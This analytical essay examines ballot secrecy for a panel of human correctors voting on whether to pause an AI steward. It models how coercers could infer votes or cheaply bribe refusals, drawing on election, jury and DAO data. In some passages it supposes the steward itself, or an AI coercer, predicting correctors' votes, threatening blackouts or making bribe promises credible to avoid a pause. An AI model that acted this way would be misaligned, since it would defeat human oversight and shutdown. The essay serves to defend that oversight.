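A coercer who is already 99 percent sure that a member voted to approve hardly changes his mind. His confidence rises to 99.3 percent if the panel announces three approvals and falls to 98.5 percent if it announces two, and only a count of zero would prove him wrong.

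Mestel and colleagues proved that in a vote with two options, seeing the result can multiply the coercer's expected gain from guessing someone's vote by at most 1 + δ, whatever he believed beforehand and whatever he hopes to gain. The first row of the table reaches that limit, since 50 percent times 1.375 is 68.8 percent. A common criticism of δ, that it covers only the choice between two possible votes, doesn't apply to yes-or-no questions, which have only two.

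Other researchers prefer to measure how uncertain the observer remains at the end. *Measuring Vote Privacy, Revisited* (Bernhard, Cortier and colleagues, 2012) does this with entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, and includes the risk from weak cryptography in the same figure. Mestel and colleagues object that if the observer knew the vote from the start, such a measure would show a total loss of privacy whatever the voting system did. That is a drawback for someone choosing a voting system, but a corrector deciding whether she is safe might still want to know that the observer knows her vote.

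A steward, or another AI working for a coercer, might have read everything a corrector had ever published and many of her messages, and might have watched her work for years. If it could predict her vote with 99 percent accuracy, it would learn almost nothing more from the count, and a secret ballot would do little to keep her opinion private. This is an inference from the formula, and how strong it is depends on how predictable correctors are when they face an unfamiliar emergency.

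The argument is weaker against coercion than it first appears. A coercer who acts on a prediction made before the vote gives the corrector no reason to obey, because the prediction is the same whether she obeys or not. To reward obedience, he needs evidence of how she voted, and δ still limits how much of that evidence the result can give him. The ballot also protects a corrector who votes against his prediction. If he is 99 percent sure she will vote yes and she votes no, the count proves him wrong only if all four of her colleagues also vote no, which has a probability of one in sixteen.

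Predictions are more useful to him before the vote, when he could use them to identify which correctors he needs to approach and which appointments to the panel he should try to prevent. Ballot secrecy does not protect against either use.

### What the independence assumption leaves out

All these figures are based on the assumption that the correctors are interchangeable and decide independently. Mestel and colleagues made the same assumption about voters, and at first they also assumed that the attacker knows exactly how likely each vote is. When they gave the attacker only approximate knowledge, attacks with copied ballots became somewhat weaker but still did serious damage.

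Real correctors would differ in how often they approve. Suppose two of the other four approve 95 percent of the time and the other two only 5 percent of the time. Their average approval rate is 50 percent, as in the first example, but a coercer who expects exactly two approvals from them will now be right 82 percent of the time. δ is therefore 0.82 instead of 0.38, and the person exposed is the undecided member between two opposed pairs, whose vote a coercer would most like to know. The rule still works when each corrector has her own probability, but a panel that used only the average would badly underestimate the danger.

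The correctors also would not decide independently. They would study the same evidence about the steward and probably discuss it, so their votes would tend to agree, and unanimous results would be more common than the binomial distribution predicts. The formula also counts only the one approval that a corrector adds to the total, not what her colleagues' votes reveal about hers. If a coercer knows that she nearly always votes with a particular colleague, he can infer her vote from the colleague's, even if the panel never publishes a count.

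## Unanimous votes and small panels

When a panel of five announces five approvals, everyone knows how each corrector voted. Definitions of ballot secrecy have to exempt this case, but a coercer can still exploit it.

Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse (2025), in *Privacy Violations in Election Results*, measured how often published results could let someone link real voters to their votes on anonymous ballots, which they call vote revelation. Election officials publish results for reporting units, such as all the voters in a precinct or only those who voted there by mail, and American voter lists usually show who took part. If everyone in a unit chose the same candidate, anyone with the list knows how each of them voted. A panel of correctors is a very small reporting unit, and a coercer may not need a list because he probably already knows the correctors' names.

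### Public, local and probabilistic revelation

Kuriwaki and colleagues call a vote publicly revealed when the result alone shows it with certainty, which happens when a unit is unanimous. A vote is locally revealed when people can deduce it from the result and votes they already know. For example, if 19 mail voters in a precinct chose Trump and one chose Biden, the Biden voter knows how the other 19 voted, but nobody else can be certain. A vote is probabilistically revealed when the result makes it at least 95 percent likely, assuming each person in the unit is equally likely to have cast each ballot. In the same precinct, an outsider would be 95 percent sure that any particular mail voter chose Trump.

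On a panel of five, the three possible splits have these effects:

| Split | Votes that everyone knows | Votes exposed to a coercer who knows how the smaller side voted | Chance that a given corrector voted with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | All five | All five | 100% |
| 4–1 | None | The other four | 80% |
| 3–2 | None | The other three | 60% |

After a four-to-one vote, the dissenter knows how all her colleagues voted. So does her coercer, if he watched her vote or cast it himself. If he has only her word for how she voted, he is less certain. Kuriwaki and colleagues point out that voters who pool their knowledge must be able to share their votes credibly. In a receipt-free system, the dissenter cannot prove that she refused, and any of her colleagues could claim the same.

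The lone dissenter's own vote is harder to identify. An outsider would have to suspect all five panelists, and each of the four approvers can rule out only themselves. But if the approvers could prove how they voted, a coercer could demand their proofs and identify the dissenter by elimination. She therefore needs a system that gives no one on the panel a receipt.

On a panel with fewer than 20 members, only a unanimous count lets someone infer a member's vote with at least 95 percent confidence. On a panel of 101, a count with up to five refusals still allows this for each member who approved. Kuriwaki and colleagues think that probabilistic revelation overstates the danger in American elections, because campaigns already know so much about individual voters and because any cut-off is arbitrary. The cut-off is arbitrary for panels too, since a coercer can make up for a less accurate guess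 with a larger bribe and has no special reason to wait for 95 percent.

### How many correctors a count exposes

If N voters choose independently, the expected number of publicly revealed votes is

E = N × (w₁ᴺ + w₂ᴺ + …)

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the probabilities that a voter picks each option. Each term in the brackets is the chance that everyone picks the same particular option. Multiplying by N gives the number of people exposed on average.

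Suppose each of five correctors independently approves with probability 0.9. All five approve with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and all five refuse with probability 0.1⁵, which is negligible. A unanimous result reveals all five votes and a split result reveals none, so the expected number of revealed votes is about 5 × 0.59, or 2.95.

| Panel | Expected revelations at p = 0.5 | At p = 0.7 | At p = 0.9 |
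|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 2.95 |
| 9 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 3.49 |
| 25 | 0.000001 | 0.003 | 1.79 |
| 101 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.002 |

When opinion is evenly split, adding a few members almost eliminates the risk of a unanimous vote, which reveals how everyone voted. When opinion is lopsided, enlarging the panel from five to nine slightly raises the expected number of people exposed, because the chance of unanimity falls only from 59 to 39 percent, while a unanimous vote exposes nine people instead of five. Each member is still less likely to be exposed on the larger panel.

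Kuriwaki and colleagues also give a formula for local revelation, which includes results just short of unanimity. At p = 0.9, a panel of five has at most one corrector on the smaller side 92 percent of the time. Even when opinion is evenly split, this happens 38 percent of the time. The smaller side never has more than two members, so a coercer who knows how those members voted always knows how everyone voted.

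They advise against using these formulas to predict revelation in real elections, partly because reporting units vary so much in size and partly because nobody knows the probabilities beforehand. A panel has a fixed size, so only the second problem applies.

### Two million voters in Arizona

Kuriwaki and colleagues based their main estimates on actual ballots from the 2020 general election in Maricopa County, Arizona, where 2,089,563 people voted in about 60 contests each. The county's cast vote records list all the choices on each anonymous ballot, along with the voter's precinct, voting method and ballot style (the set of contests the voter could vote in). The researchers grouped the ballots in several ways, looked for unanimous groups, and counted every voter who would have at least one vote revealed. They assumed that the observer had a complete list of who voted, so the figures are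 for potential revelation.

| What officials publish | Voters with at least one vote publicly revealed | Share of all voters |
|---|---|---|
| Results by precinct | 19 | 0.0009% |
| Results by precinct and voting method (the county's practice) | 1,088 | 0.05% |
| Individual ballot records | 3,492 | 0.17% |

Publishing individual ballots reveals more because it divides the voters into smaller groups. The county had 743 precincts but 4,397 combinations of precinct, ballot style and voting method. If ten people in one of those combinations all voted for the same presidential candidate, the records reveal how all ten voted for president, but not which of them supported a tax proposal that divided them.

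Provisional and federal-only ballots made up 0.6 percent of all ballots but accounted for 86 percent of the voters exposed by individual ballot records. Provisional ballots go to people whose eligibility officials still have to check, for instance because their names are missing from the precinct's register. Federal-only ballots go to people who have not shown the proof of citizenship that Arizona requires for state elections. Only about one in 4,000 people who used neither type had a vote revealed.

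When all but one person in a group voted the same way, the lone dissenter could deduce how the others voted. This exposed a vote of 56 more voters with results by precinct, and 2,798 more with individual ballot records. Contests that many people skipped, such as votes on whether to keep a judge, seldom revealed anything, because a single blank meant the vote was not unanimous. In the county's 2022 primary, a third as many people voted in the same number of precincts, and each voter was two to five times as likely to have a vote revealed.

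The low overall rates come from large groups, so they shouldn't reassure a panel. No one in Maricopa County voted in a precinct with five or fewer voters. The closest comparison to a panel is the provisional voters, two-thirds of whom were in groups of ten or fewer when officials separated them by precinct and ballot style. About 27 percent of provisional voters had at least one vote revealed. This shows how quickly protection disappears in small groups, though it doesn't predict the rate for a panel, because each of those voters took part in many contests and a panel decides one question at a time.

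Officials can often avoid the problem by combining groups. *Cast vote records*, a database of American ballots from 2020, merges some precincts for this reason. A panel of five has no other group to merge with, and it can't withhold the result because the steward needs it.

Withholding small counts can make votes impossible to verify. *vVote* (Culnane, Ryan and colleagues, 2014) describes an electronic system that took 1,121 votes in the state election in Victoria, Australia, that year. Many electoral divisions had too few electronic votes to publish, so nobody could verify those votes. The designers attribute this problem to the small scale of the trial, and larger numbers would have solved it.

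### Rules that require unanimity

A unanimous result can happen under any threshold, but a unanimity rule, which requires n approvals out of n, exposes votes even if the panel never publishes a count. If a pause needs five approvals out of five and passes, all five correctors must have approved it. A threshold of one approval out of five also exposes votes when a pause fails, because all five must have refused.

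Kellogg Insight's *Happy Voters or Happy Outcomes?*, an account of Gradwohl's research on small committees, says that when a committee announces only the winner, nobody can determine who supported the decision or how many did. That is true for intermediate thresholds if the observer doesn't already know anyone's vote, but it is false whenever one possible outcome requires a unanimous vote.

The privacy level δ shows how much this matters. In the table, each corrector votes independently and the panel publishes only the outcome:

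| Approvals needed | Outcome that reveals every vote | δ if the others approve with probability 0.9 | δ if they approve with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | Passed | 0.66 | 0.0001 |
| 3 of 5 | None | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 of 5 | Not passed | 0.0001 | 0.66 |

Suppose a corrector would need more than $40,000 to vote against her judgement, and her colleagues usually approve. When all five members must approve, she might accept a bribe of about $61,000 to refuse. When three of the five are enough, the bribe has to exceed about $820,000.

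If all five correctors must approve a pause, a successful pause reveals that every one of them approved. If the pause fails, at least one person refused, but the outcome doesn't show who. An observer who thought that each corrector had a 10 percent chance of refusing would then raise that figure to 24 percent. This rule helps a coercer who wants to block corrections, because he needs only one refusal, and if he doesn't get it, he knows that everyone he threatened disobeyed him. A rule of one out of five gives the same advantages to a coercer who wants to force a correction through.

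A coercer can also use a balancing attack to turn an ordinary threshold into something like a unanimity rule. If he controls one refusal fewer than he needs to block a correction, it passes only if every other corrector approves. On a panel of 25 with a threshold of 13, he has to control 12 people to do this. Similarly, if he is one approval short of forcing a correction through, it fails only if every other corrector refuses. In both cases he learns the most about individual votes when he has narrowly failed, which is also when he has the most reason to take revenge.

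Many juries use unanimity rules because they have advantages. *The Hung Jury*, by Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, reports that juries assess the evidence less thoroughly when a majority is enough for a verdict. It also reviews a study by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel of 3,576 American criminal trials, mostly from the 1950s, in which about one jury in twenty failed to reach a verdict. The rate was only about half as high in Oregon and Louisiana, where juries did not have to be unanimous. A panel that required unanimity might therefore examine the case for a pause more carefully, but it would more often fail to order one, and every pause it ordered would reveal how all its members had voted.

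### Why large panels also agree

Because correctors would share the same evidence, even a large panel could often be unanimous.

Suppose half of all proposals are clear, and each corrector approves these with probability 0.99. The other half are even, and each corrector approves these with probability 0.5. Correctors vote independently within each kind of proposal. On average, each corrector approves 74.5 percent of proposals. The next table compares this panel with one whose members approve every proposal with probability 0.745.

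| Panel | Chance of unanimity with clear and even cases | Chance with the same average in every case |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51% | 23% |
| 9 | 46% | 7% |
| 25 | 39% | 0.06% |
| 101 | 18% | less than one in a trillion |

For a panel of 25, nearly all of the 39 percent comes from clear cases. Half the cases are clear, and in those all 25 correctors approve with probability 0.99²⁵, or about 0.78. An observer who knew only the correctors' average approval rate would expect a unanimous vote about once in 1,600 decisions, but it would happen in about two out of five.

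The proportions in this example are invented, but shared evidence does push real decision-makers towards agreement. *Juror First Votes in Criminal Trials* (Garvey, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2004) studied the first votes of about 3,000 jurors in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington. In all four places, jurors were more likely to vote guilty when the trial judge had rated the evidence as stronger before the verdict. Similarly, in Kalven and Zeisel's older figures, juries failed to agree in 10 percent of the cases that the judge considered close, but in only 2 to 5 percent of those where the evidence clearly favoured one side.

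The US Supreme Court, which has nine justices and so is about the size of a small panel, is also often unanimous. Lee, Broedersz and Bialek (2013), in *Statistical mechanics of the US Supreme Court*, found that 36 percent of votes were unanimous on average across 18 periods in which the Court's membership did not change. They calculated that if the justices had voted independently from 1994 to 2005, only about 1 percent of votes would have been unanimous. Truscott and Feldman's *Download the SCOTUSblog Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term* put the unanimous share at 42 percent for that term. In June 2026, KION's *It's a 6-3 Supreme Court* (2026) reported that the Court had been unanimous in more than half of its 46 decisions so far that term, although the big decisions at the end of a term seldom are.

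The Court's record suggests that appointing correctors with opposing views would have only a limited effect on how often a panel is unanimous. Lee and colleagues found that every pair of justices tended to vote together, including the most liberal and the most conservative. They also found little sign that the unanimous cases were especially easy, which counts against simply dividing cases into clear and even ones. Some of the agreement may instead come from the justices influencing one another. Whatever the cause, a coercer who sees a 9–0 tally knows how each person voted.

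Agreement may persist in groups larger than the Court. *Strong consensus on US Supreme Court spans a century* (2017) models groups of up to 36 justices, including people who never served together. If all 36 voted independently and each was equally likely to take either side, they would all take a particular side about once in 69 billion votes. The model predicts far more agreement, but beyond about 20 justices, each additional one reduces the chance of unanimity about as much as an independent voter would. This is weaker evidence than the Court's real votes because no court of 36 justices ever met, but it suggests that a panel would have to be much larger than nine to make unanimity rare.

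Because correctors see the same evidence, secrecy protects them least when the case for a correction is strongest. On a panel of 25 that publishes its count, δ is 0.16 when opinion is evenly split and 0.79 when each colleague approves with probability 0.99. On a panel of 101, it rises from 0.08 to 0.37. At that 0.99 probability, the larger panel is unanimous only about a third of the time, but it almost always has so few refusals that an observer can be at least 95 percent sure that any given corrector approved. If the evidence clearly favours leaving the steward alone, the count exposes those who refused a pause, which helps a coercer who wanted one. Publishing only the outcome would avoid most of this exposure if the threshold is well below unanimity.

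### Whether exposure matters when everyone agreed

One could argue that a unanimous result does little harm because it singles nobody out. The Maricopa study partly supports this. The exposed votes it found for Biden and Trump mostly matched the views of the voters' neighbours. Only one precinct was unanimous for president, and about three in four voters within ten miles of it had made the same choice. People who share their neighbours' opinions have less to fear from them. The few exposed Libertarians were more vulnerable, since hardly anyone nearby agreed with them.

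But a coercer may disagree with the majority. A government that wanted the steward left running could punish all five correctors for voting to pause it. Punishing five people is harder than punishing one, which might deter a small faction, but probably not a state or an AI with a lot at stake.

A unanimous vote also doesn't prove that everyone agreed. In *A Jury of One*, Waters and Hans (2009) analysed answers from 3,497 jurors in serious criminal cases. After the trial, each juror said what verdict they would have given as a "one-person jury". On 38 percent of the juries, at least one juror would have decided differently from the jury, and other ways of comparing the answers raised the figure to as much as 54 percent. Most often, there was one dissenter. Across all the juries, 269 jurors had gone along with a decision they would not have made alone, while 82 had held out and prevented a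 verdict.

Those 269 jurors had not necessarily given in to pressure. More than 40 percent of them said they had changed their minds during the discussion, and some may have answered the question with the opinion they held before the discussion. Dissenters were also more likely than other jurors to report that their jury had used secret ballots. Secrecy may encourage disagreement, or juries that already disagreed may have been more likely to choose secret ballots.

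If correctors behave similarly, a 5–0 vote could include somebody who had doubts and approved only because her colleagues did. The count would expose her to the same punishment as the others. She could tell the coercer she had privately disagreed, but so could everyone else, and he would have no reason to believe any of them.

The risk of exposure can also change how a corrector votes. If she sees overwhelming evidence for a pause, she can expect her colleagues to approve it, and she knows that a unanimous count would prove she had approved it too. If she refuses out of fear, the vote is no longer unanimous and nobody is certain how she voted, but the coercer still gets the refusal he wanted. So even if no votes on such a panel were exposed, that would not show that its secrecy was working.

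One refusal also protects the approvers, because each can claim to be the person who refused. Correctors who support a pause might therefore occasionally refuse on purpose. If five supporters on a three-of-five panel each did so with probability 0.2, at least one would refuse 67 percent of the time, but about 6 percent of the time three or more would refuse and the pause would fail. If 25 supporters on a panel with a threshold of 13 each refused with probability 0.05, at least one would refuse 72 percent of the time, with almost no risk of defeating the pause. This protection is limited, however, because after a vote of 24 to one, a coercer can still be 96 percent sure that any particular corrector approved, and that may be sure enough for him.

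## Margins, unequal votes and threats tied to the result

When five correctors have one vote each, ten different groups of approvers could produce a three-to-two result. An exact result reveals much more about how each person voted if some votes count for more than others. States or institutions that shared power over an AI steward might insist on weighted votes like those of shareholders, and they would probably have to publish the weights for anyone to trust the arrangement.

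In *Defining Privacy for Weighted Votes, Single and Multi-Voter Coercion*, Dreier, Lafourcade and Lakhnech give the example of a company in which Alice holds 66 percent of the shares and Bob 34 percent. Any published result reveals how both of them voted. If Alice instead holds 50 percent and Bob and Carol 25 percent each, a tie leaves some doubt, because either Alice voted yes or the other two did.

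The usual formal test of ballot secrecy requires that an observer can't tell when two voters swap votes. Unequal weights also make this test unsuitable. Suppose Alice holds 50 percent of the vote and Bob and Carol hold 25 percent each. If Carol votes yes, swapping Alice's yes with Bob's no visibly lowers the yes total from 75 to 50 percent. Dreier and colleagues therefore require only that any two elections with the same result look the same to an observer. A voting system can pass their test even if its results expose every voter, so a weighted panel using such a system would still have to check whether its totals reveal how members voted.

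### Working out votes from a weighted total

*B-Privacy* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks on weighted votes that require only the published total and a list of who voted and with what weight.

Suppose a panel has five institutions, with 40 votes for A, 17 for B, 16 for C, 14 for D and 13 for E. The panel announces that a pause has passed by 69 votes to 31. Announcing only the margin of 38 would reveal just as much, because everyone knows the votes total 100.

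In the first attack, the attacker looks for heavy voters. A's 40 votes are more than the 31 cast against the pause, so A must have approved. Without A, the other four institutions cast 29 votes for the pause and 31 against. The attacker repeats the check on these smaller totals, since removing one heavy voter can expose the next. Here the second check reveals nothing, because none of the four has more than 29 votes.

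In the second attack, the attacker looks for a group whose weights add up to the remaining total. Of the other four voters, only C and E have weights that add up to 29, so the attacker learns that they approved and that B and D refused, and now knows all five votes.

If the panel had announced 70 votes for the pause, he could have worked out A's vote but no others, because B and E together have 30 votes and so do C and D. But only four of the 32 ways these institutions can vote produce an ambiguous total like this. The next table gives the privacy level δ for this panel and two others when each institution is equally likely to vote either way.

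| Weights | δ for the largest institution | δ for each of the others | Combinations of votes that expose everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 17, 16, 14, 13 | 1 | 0.88 | 28 of 32 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 2 of 32 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 2 of 32 |

A panel that needs unequal votes would therefore do better with a few simple weights than with precise ones. In the second row, the four smaller institutions are safer than they would be with equal votes, because an observer often can't tell whether two of the approvals came from the largest institution or from two small ones. The same weighting gives the largest institution a higher δ.

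### Tests on token-governed organizations

The best evidence on weighted votes comes from decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, which manage shared funds through votes weighted by how many crypto tokens each member holds. DAOs generally publish individual votes, so Breckenridge and colleagues could run both attacks on the totals alone, as if the ballots had been secret, and check the answers against the real votes. They tested 3,844 proposals that 31 DAOs voted on between September 2020 and February 2025.

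The attacks identified at least one vote in 81.0 percent of the proposals and every vote in 29.2 percent. In proposals where they identified any votes, they exposed 41.6 percent of the ballots on average but 85.1 percent of the voting weight, because voters with the most weight are the easiest to identify.

The attacks were most successful on small votes, recovering every vote in 90.1 percent of the 878 proposals with 45 or fewer voters. In the other 87, they fell short only because members with identical weights had voted differently. Computing time set the limit of 45. Testing every combination of 45 voters would take about 35 trillion sums, but an attacker can split the list in half, compute a few million sums for each half, and look for pairs that add up to the total.

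A large electorate did not guarantee secrecy. Arbitrum is a DAO with roughly ten times as many voters per proposal as another DAO, Aavegotchi, but a few voters hold much more of its voting weight. When the winning margin was over 90 percent, the search for heavy voters exposed 88.0 percent of the weight at Arbitrum and 38.1 percent at Aavegotchi. Lopsided results are dangerous because more voters then hold more weight than the entire losing side.

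Token holdings are typically recorded to 18 decimal places, so two groups of voters almost never have the same total by accident. States would probably have rounder voting weights, which would give them some protection. But a panel of correctors would be much smaller than most DAOs, and in the five-institution example, whole-number weights were enough to expose nearly every combination.

Both attacks start from a list of weights, so hiding the weights would weaken them. Nazirkhanova, Gunjur and colleagues (2025), in *Kite*, designed a system that could do this for DAOs whose members delegate their voting power. It encrypts each delegate's total. They warn that one delegate could then gather enough votes to pass a proposal alone without anyone noticing, and suggest publishing approximate totals from time to time. For a panel of correctors, that danger seems worse than the attacks, because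 the public could not tell whether a single institution controlled the steward's off switch.

### What a bribe has to cost

People already buy DAO votes. According to Breckenridge and colleagues, vote-buying is a market worth more than $250 million in one crypto protocol, Curve, and a service called LobbyFi commands 8 to 14 percent of the votes on major Arbitrum proposals. To calculate how much a published result helps a buyer, they model bribery as a game with three steps:

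1. The coercer promises each voter a sum of money and says which published results will trigger the payment.
2. Each voter knows her own preferences but only the likely preferences of the others. She casts whichever vote is worth more to her on average.
3. The organizers publish the result, and the coercer pays those whose condition it meets.

The game assumes that the voting system resists coercion, so the coercer can learn about votes only from the published result. The system's B-privacy, short for bribery privacy, is the smallest total he has to promise for a given chance of success.

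Two probabilities determine whether a voter accepts. Her pivotality, Δ, is the probability that her vote changes the outcome. Her bribe margin, α, is how much obeying raises her chance of being paid, which is p − q in the earlier formula for bribes. Let S be her stake, meaning what it is worth to her to get the outcome she wants. Obeying costs her Δ × S on average, so the coercer has to promise a bribe b with

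b > Δ × S / α.

The earlier formula took a voter's loss from voting against her judgement as given. Here that loss depends on how likely she thinks her vote is to affect the result.

Breckenridge and colleagues prove that a coercer who can choose which results to pay for does best to pay for every result that is more likely if the voter obeyed than if she disobeyed. An observer guessing her vote from the result follows the same rule, so when everyone has one yes-or-no vote, the best bribe margin equals δ. The margin is 1 if the panel publishes every vote and Δ if it publishes only the outcome. In the second case, Δ cancels out of the formula, leaving b > S.

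For example, suppose a pause needs three approvals out of five. One corrector wants it badly enough to give up $1 million for it, and each of her four colleagues will approve with probability 0.9. Exactly two of them approve with probability 0.0486, and only then does her vote decide the matter. A coercer who wants her to refuse faces these costs, as long as his offer doesn't change how her colleagues vote:

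| What the panel publishes | When he should pay | Bribe margin | Bribe must exceed | Share of her stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote | She refuses | 1 | $48,600 | 5% |
| The count | Fewer than five approve | 0.66 | $74,000 | 7% |
| Only the outcome | The pause fails | 0.05 | $1,000,000 | 100% |

The voter sells her vote cheaply in the first two cases because she expects the pause to pass without it. When the panel publishes only the outcome, she gets the bribe only if the pause fails, so her vote changes whether she is paid exactly when it changes whether the pause passes.

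If her colleagues are evenly split, hiding the count does not lower δ, so it does not raise the price of a bribe. The bribe then has to exceed 38 percent of her stake if the panel publishes every vote, and 100 percent if it publishes only the count or only the outcome.

Even at p = 0.9, the protection is smaller than the table suggests, because B-privacy measures what a coercer promises, not what he pays on average. If the panel publishes only the outcome and she refuses, the pause fails only about 5 percent of the time. His average payment on the $1 million promise is therefore about $52,000, close to the price of an openly visible vote, and he pays only when the pause fails, as he wanted. Hiding the count would stop a coercer who could not raise $1 million or could not persuade her that he would pay it, but it would do little to stop a state.

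The calculation also changes when a coercer bribes several people, since each bribe affects how likely the others are to be decisive. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* finds that bribing more members than he needs can make each vote cheaper, because members who expect a comfortable majority think their own votes matter less. In its example, a committee of three votes on a proposal that would cost each member up to 1. Paying each of the three slightly more than 8/27, or about 0.3, guarantees that it passes.

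Breckenridge and colleagues simulated bribery in 3,582 DAO proposals so that all the voters could react to one another, using preferences inferred from the real votes. A 90 percent chance of reversing the result cost the coercer 2.9 times as much on average when only the winner was published as when every vote was. The ratio rose to 14.2 in the 649 proposals where at least five voters would have had to switch sides to change the outcome.

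Voters with large weights explain most of the difference. On almost every yes-or-no proposal at a DAO called Balancer, one member held more than half the weight, so the outcome alone revealed that member's vote. In the example of the five institutions, A could have reversed the 69 to 31 result by itself. Limiting the largest weights may therefore protect a panel more than hiding its totals would.

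### Offers that pay only a decisive voter

A coercer who can see individual votes may be able to pay less than 5 percent of a corrector's stake. In *Bribing Voters*, Dal Bó (2004) imagines three neighbours who jointly own a green area and vote on whether to sell it cheaply to a developer. All three oppose the sale. The developer offers each of them a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation for losing the green area if that vote is decisive.

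Each neighbour can see that voting yes is better whatever the others do, because a neighbour whose vote isn't decisive earns a penny without changing the result, and one whose vote is decisive is compensated for the loss. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive and no compensation is due. The developer gets the land approved for three pennies in bribes.

The same offer would work on a panel of five that needs three approvals for a pause. A coercer promises each corrector $1 for refusing and another $1 million if her refusal is decisive, which happens when exactly three refuse and she is one of them. If no corrector's stake is above $1 million, all five refuse and he pays a total of $5.

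Dal Bó assumes that the briber can observe how every member voted. A coercer who saw only a count of two approvals and three refusals would know that each refusal was decisive, but not whom to pay. Dal Bó finds that a briber who sees only the count can still make offers that might work at almost no cost. But these offers are complicated, every voter has to know about them, and they can fail if voters choose at random.

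If the briber sees only the decision, he has to compensate a bare majority in full. For the panel of five, that raises the price from $5 to slightly more than $3 million. The price is much higher than in the bribery game because Dal Bó requires offers that work whatever a member expects the others to do. Under that requirement, paying a flat price for each visible vote costs the same amount. Secrecy raises the price in this model because the briber can't single out decisive voters. The published version, *Bribing Voters* (2007), calls the ability to reward decisive voters differently a key condition.

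A unanimity rule also defeats the scheme when someone wants to force a pause, but not when someone wants to block one. If a pause needs all five correctors to approve, every approval is decisive, so anyone who wants to force the pause has to compensate all five. Someone who wants to block it needs only one refusal. He can make the same cheap offer to everyone, and when all five vote against the pause, no single vote is decisive.

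Correctors who dislike voting against their judgement, whatever the outcome, would cost more to bribe. If each required $40,000, the cheapest scheme would cost about $200,000 instead of $5. Outside pressure can also make bribery more expensive. Delegates who represent a state or an institution may fear punishment at home for a bad vote, but this fear makes them harder to bribe only if their votes are public. Dal Bó concludes that committees should vote in secret unless such pressure is both strong and well informed. By the same formulas, public voting on a panel of five makes bribery cheaper unless each delegate's fear of punishment is at least one and a half times as great as the harm of the decision itself.

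Secrecy can also interfere with another defence. Dal Bó shows that members could protect themselves by agreeing beforehand that anyone who votes the briber's way must pay the others. To enforce this, they would have to see one another's votes.

A bribe that the coercer expects never to pay works only if people believe he would pay it. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a similar trick, conceived by Andrew Miller, against a scheme that rewards voters for agreeing with the majority. The attacker promises people who vote for a false answer slightly more than the usual reward if that answer loses, and nothing if it wins. Everyone then does best to vote for it, so it wins and he pays nothing. Buterin notes that a blockchain contract that pays automatically could make the promise believable. If individual votes were public, an AI with no reputation for honesty could presumably make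 its own promises believable in the same way.

It is unclear how well such offers would work on real people. Dal Bó suggests that they could help explain why some American interest groups receive political benefits worth around 10,000 times what they spend, but this is only indirect evidence. Buterin notes that in theory such offers could also defeat Bitcoin's method for agreeing on transactions, but that the method has survived, perhaps because enough participants are altruistic. Correctors might likewise turn down an offer that a purely selfish person would accept.

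### Threats against the whole panel

Ballot secrecy does not stop a coercer who threatens to punish all five correctors if a pause passes, because he only has to notice that the steward has stopped. The bribery game shows how large such a threat has to be. Let T be the harm that each corrector would suffer. Approving raises the chance of both the pause and the punishment by Δ, so a corrector who cares only about the consequences compares Δ × S with Δ × T. Since Δ cancels out, she refuses whenever T is larger than S, even if she is certain that nobody will ever see her ballot.

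A corrector who also dislikes voting against her judgement is harder to move. If doing so costs her c, she refuses only when

T > S + c / Δ.

With c at $40,000 and the other four members of a panel of five each approving with probability 0.9, the threatened harm has to exceed her stake by about $823,000. On a panel of 25 with a threshold of 13, it would have to exceed her stake by more than $50 billion, because she is almost certain that the pause will pass however she votes and so has little reason to betray her judgement. But this protection depends on her confidence in her colleagues, who have received the same threat. If the threat makes correctors doubt one another, it can become more effective without the coercer increasing the harm. For example, if she thinks that each of the other four on the panel of five is now as likely to refuse as to approve, the harm has to exceed her stake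 by only about $107,000.

Publishing the count lets him threaten to punish everyone if all five approve. If each of her colleagues approves with probability 0.9, a corrector's own approval raises the chance of punishment by 66 percentage points but the chance of the pause by only 5. Leaving aside any dislike of voting against her judgement, she refuses if the harm exceeds about 7 percent of her stake. If the threat were tied to the outcome, the harm would have to exceed her whole stake. The threat against a unanimous vote is less reliable than this suggests, because a corrector who expects somebody else to refuse can safely approve. Publishing only the outcome would rule out this threat, though not one tied to the outcome.

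Threats tied to the result already affect elections. *Electoral Competition Under the Threat of Political Unrest* (Ellman and Wantchekon, 2000) models a two-party election in which the losing party or an outsider, such as an army, a militia or a foreign power, can cause unrest if it dislikes the winner's policy. The threat depends only on that policy, so the model works the same way whether or not ballots are secret.

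The outcome depends on whether everyone knows how much the threatening side will tolerate. If they do, voters elect its opponent, which then compromises just enough to prevent unrest. Ellman and Wantchekon see this pattern in Chile, where a centre-left coalition won the election that ended Pinochet's rule and then kept many of his economic policies. If people don't know the limit, they may vote for the threatening side to be safe. Ellman and Wantchekon's example is El Salvador's first election after its civil war.

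If correctors behaved similarly, a panel that knew what a coercer would tolerate might order a short pause when the evidence called for dissolving the steward, while a panel that didn't know might leave the steward alone. In either case, the coercer would have changed the decision without carrying out the threat or learning how anyone voted.

The steward could be in the strongest position to make such a threat. If it runs a continent's electricity supply, the correctors know that stopping it could cause blackouts, and they could take this into account even if the steward never mentioned it. Tested backup systems and a way to hand control gradually to human operators would reduce the harm that a pause could do. Bodyguards and safe housing could protect the correctors from a coercer who threatened them personally, but would not protect a city that he threatened instead.

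## Repeated votes, abstention and timing

A panel that oversees a steward for years will vote many times, often on the same question, and a coercer can compare the results. Two counts that are each safe to publish can together reveal how somebody voted.

Suppose a panel of five votes on a pause that needs three approvals, and the pause fails by two votes to three. A week later somebody proposes it again while Corrector 4 is in hospital, and it fails by one vote to three. If the other four voted as before, the missing approval was hers. On the same assumption, a second count of two to two would mean that she had refused the first time. An automatic "no" from her device would not hide her earlier approval, because the approvals would still fall from two to one, and the coercer may know that she is in hospital or may even have put her there.

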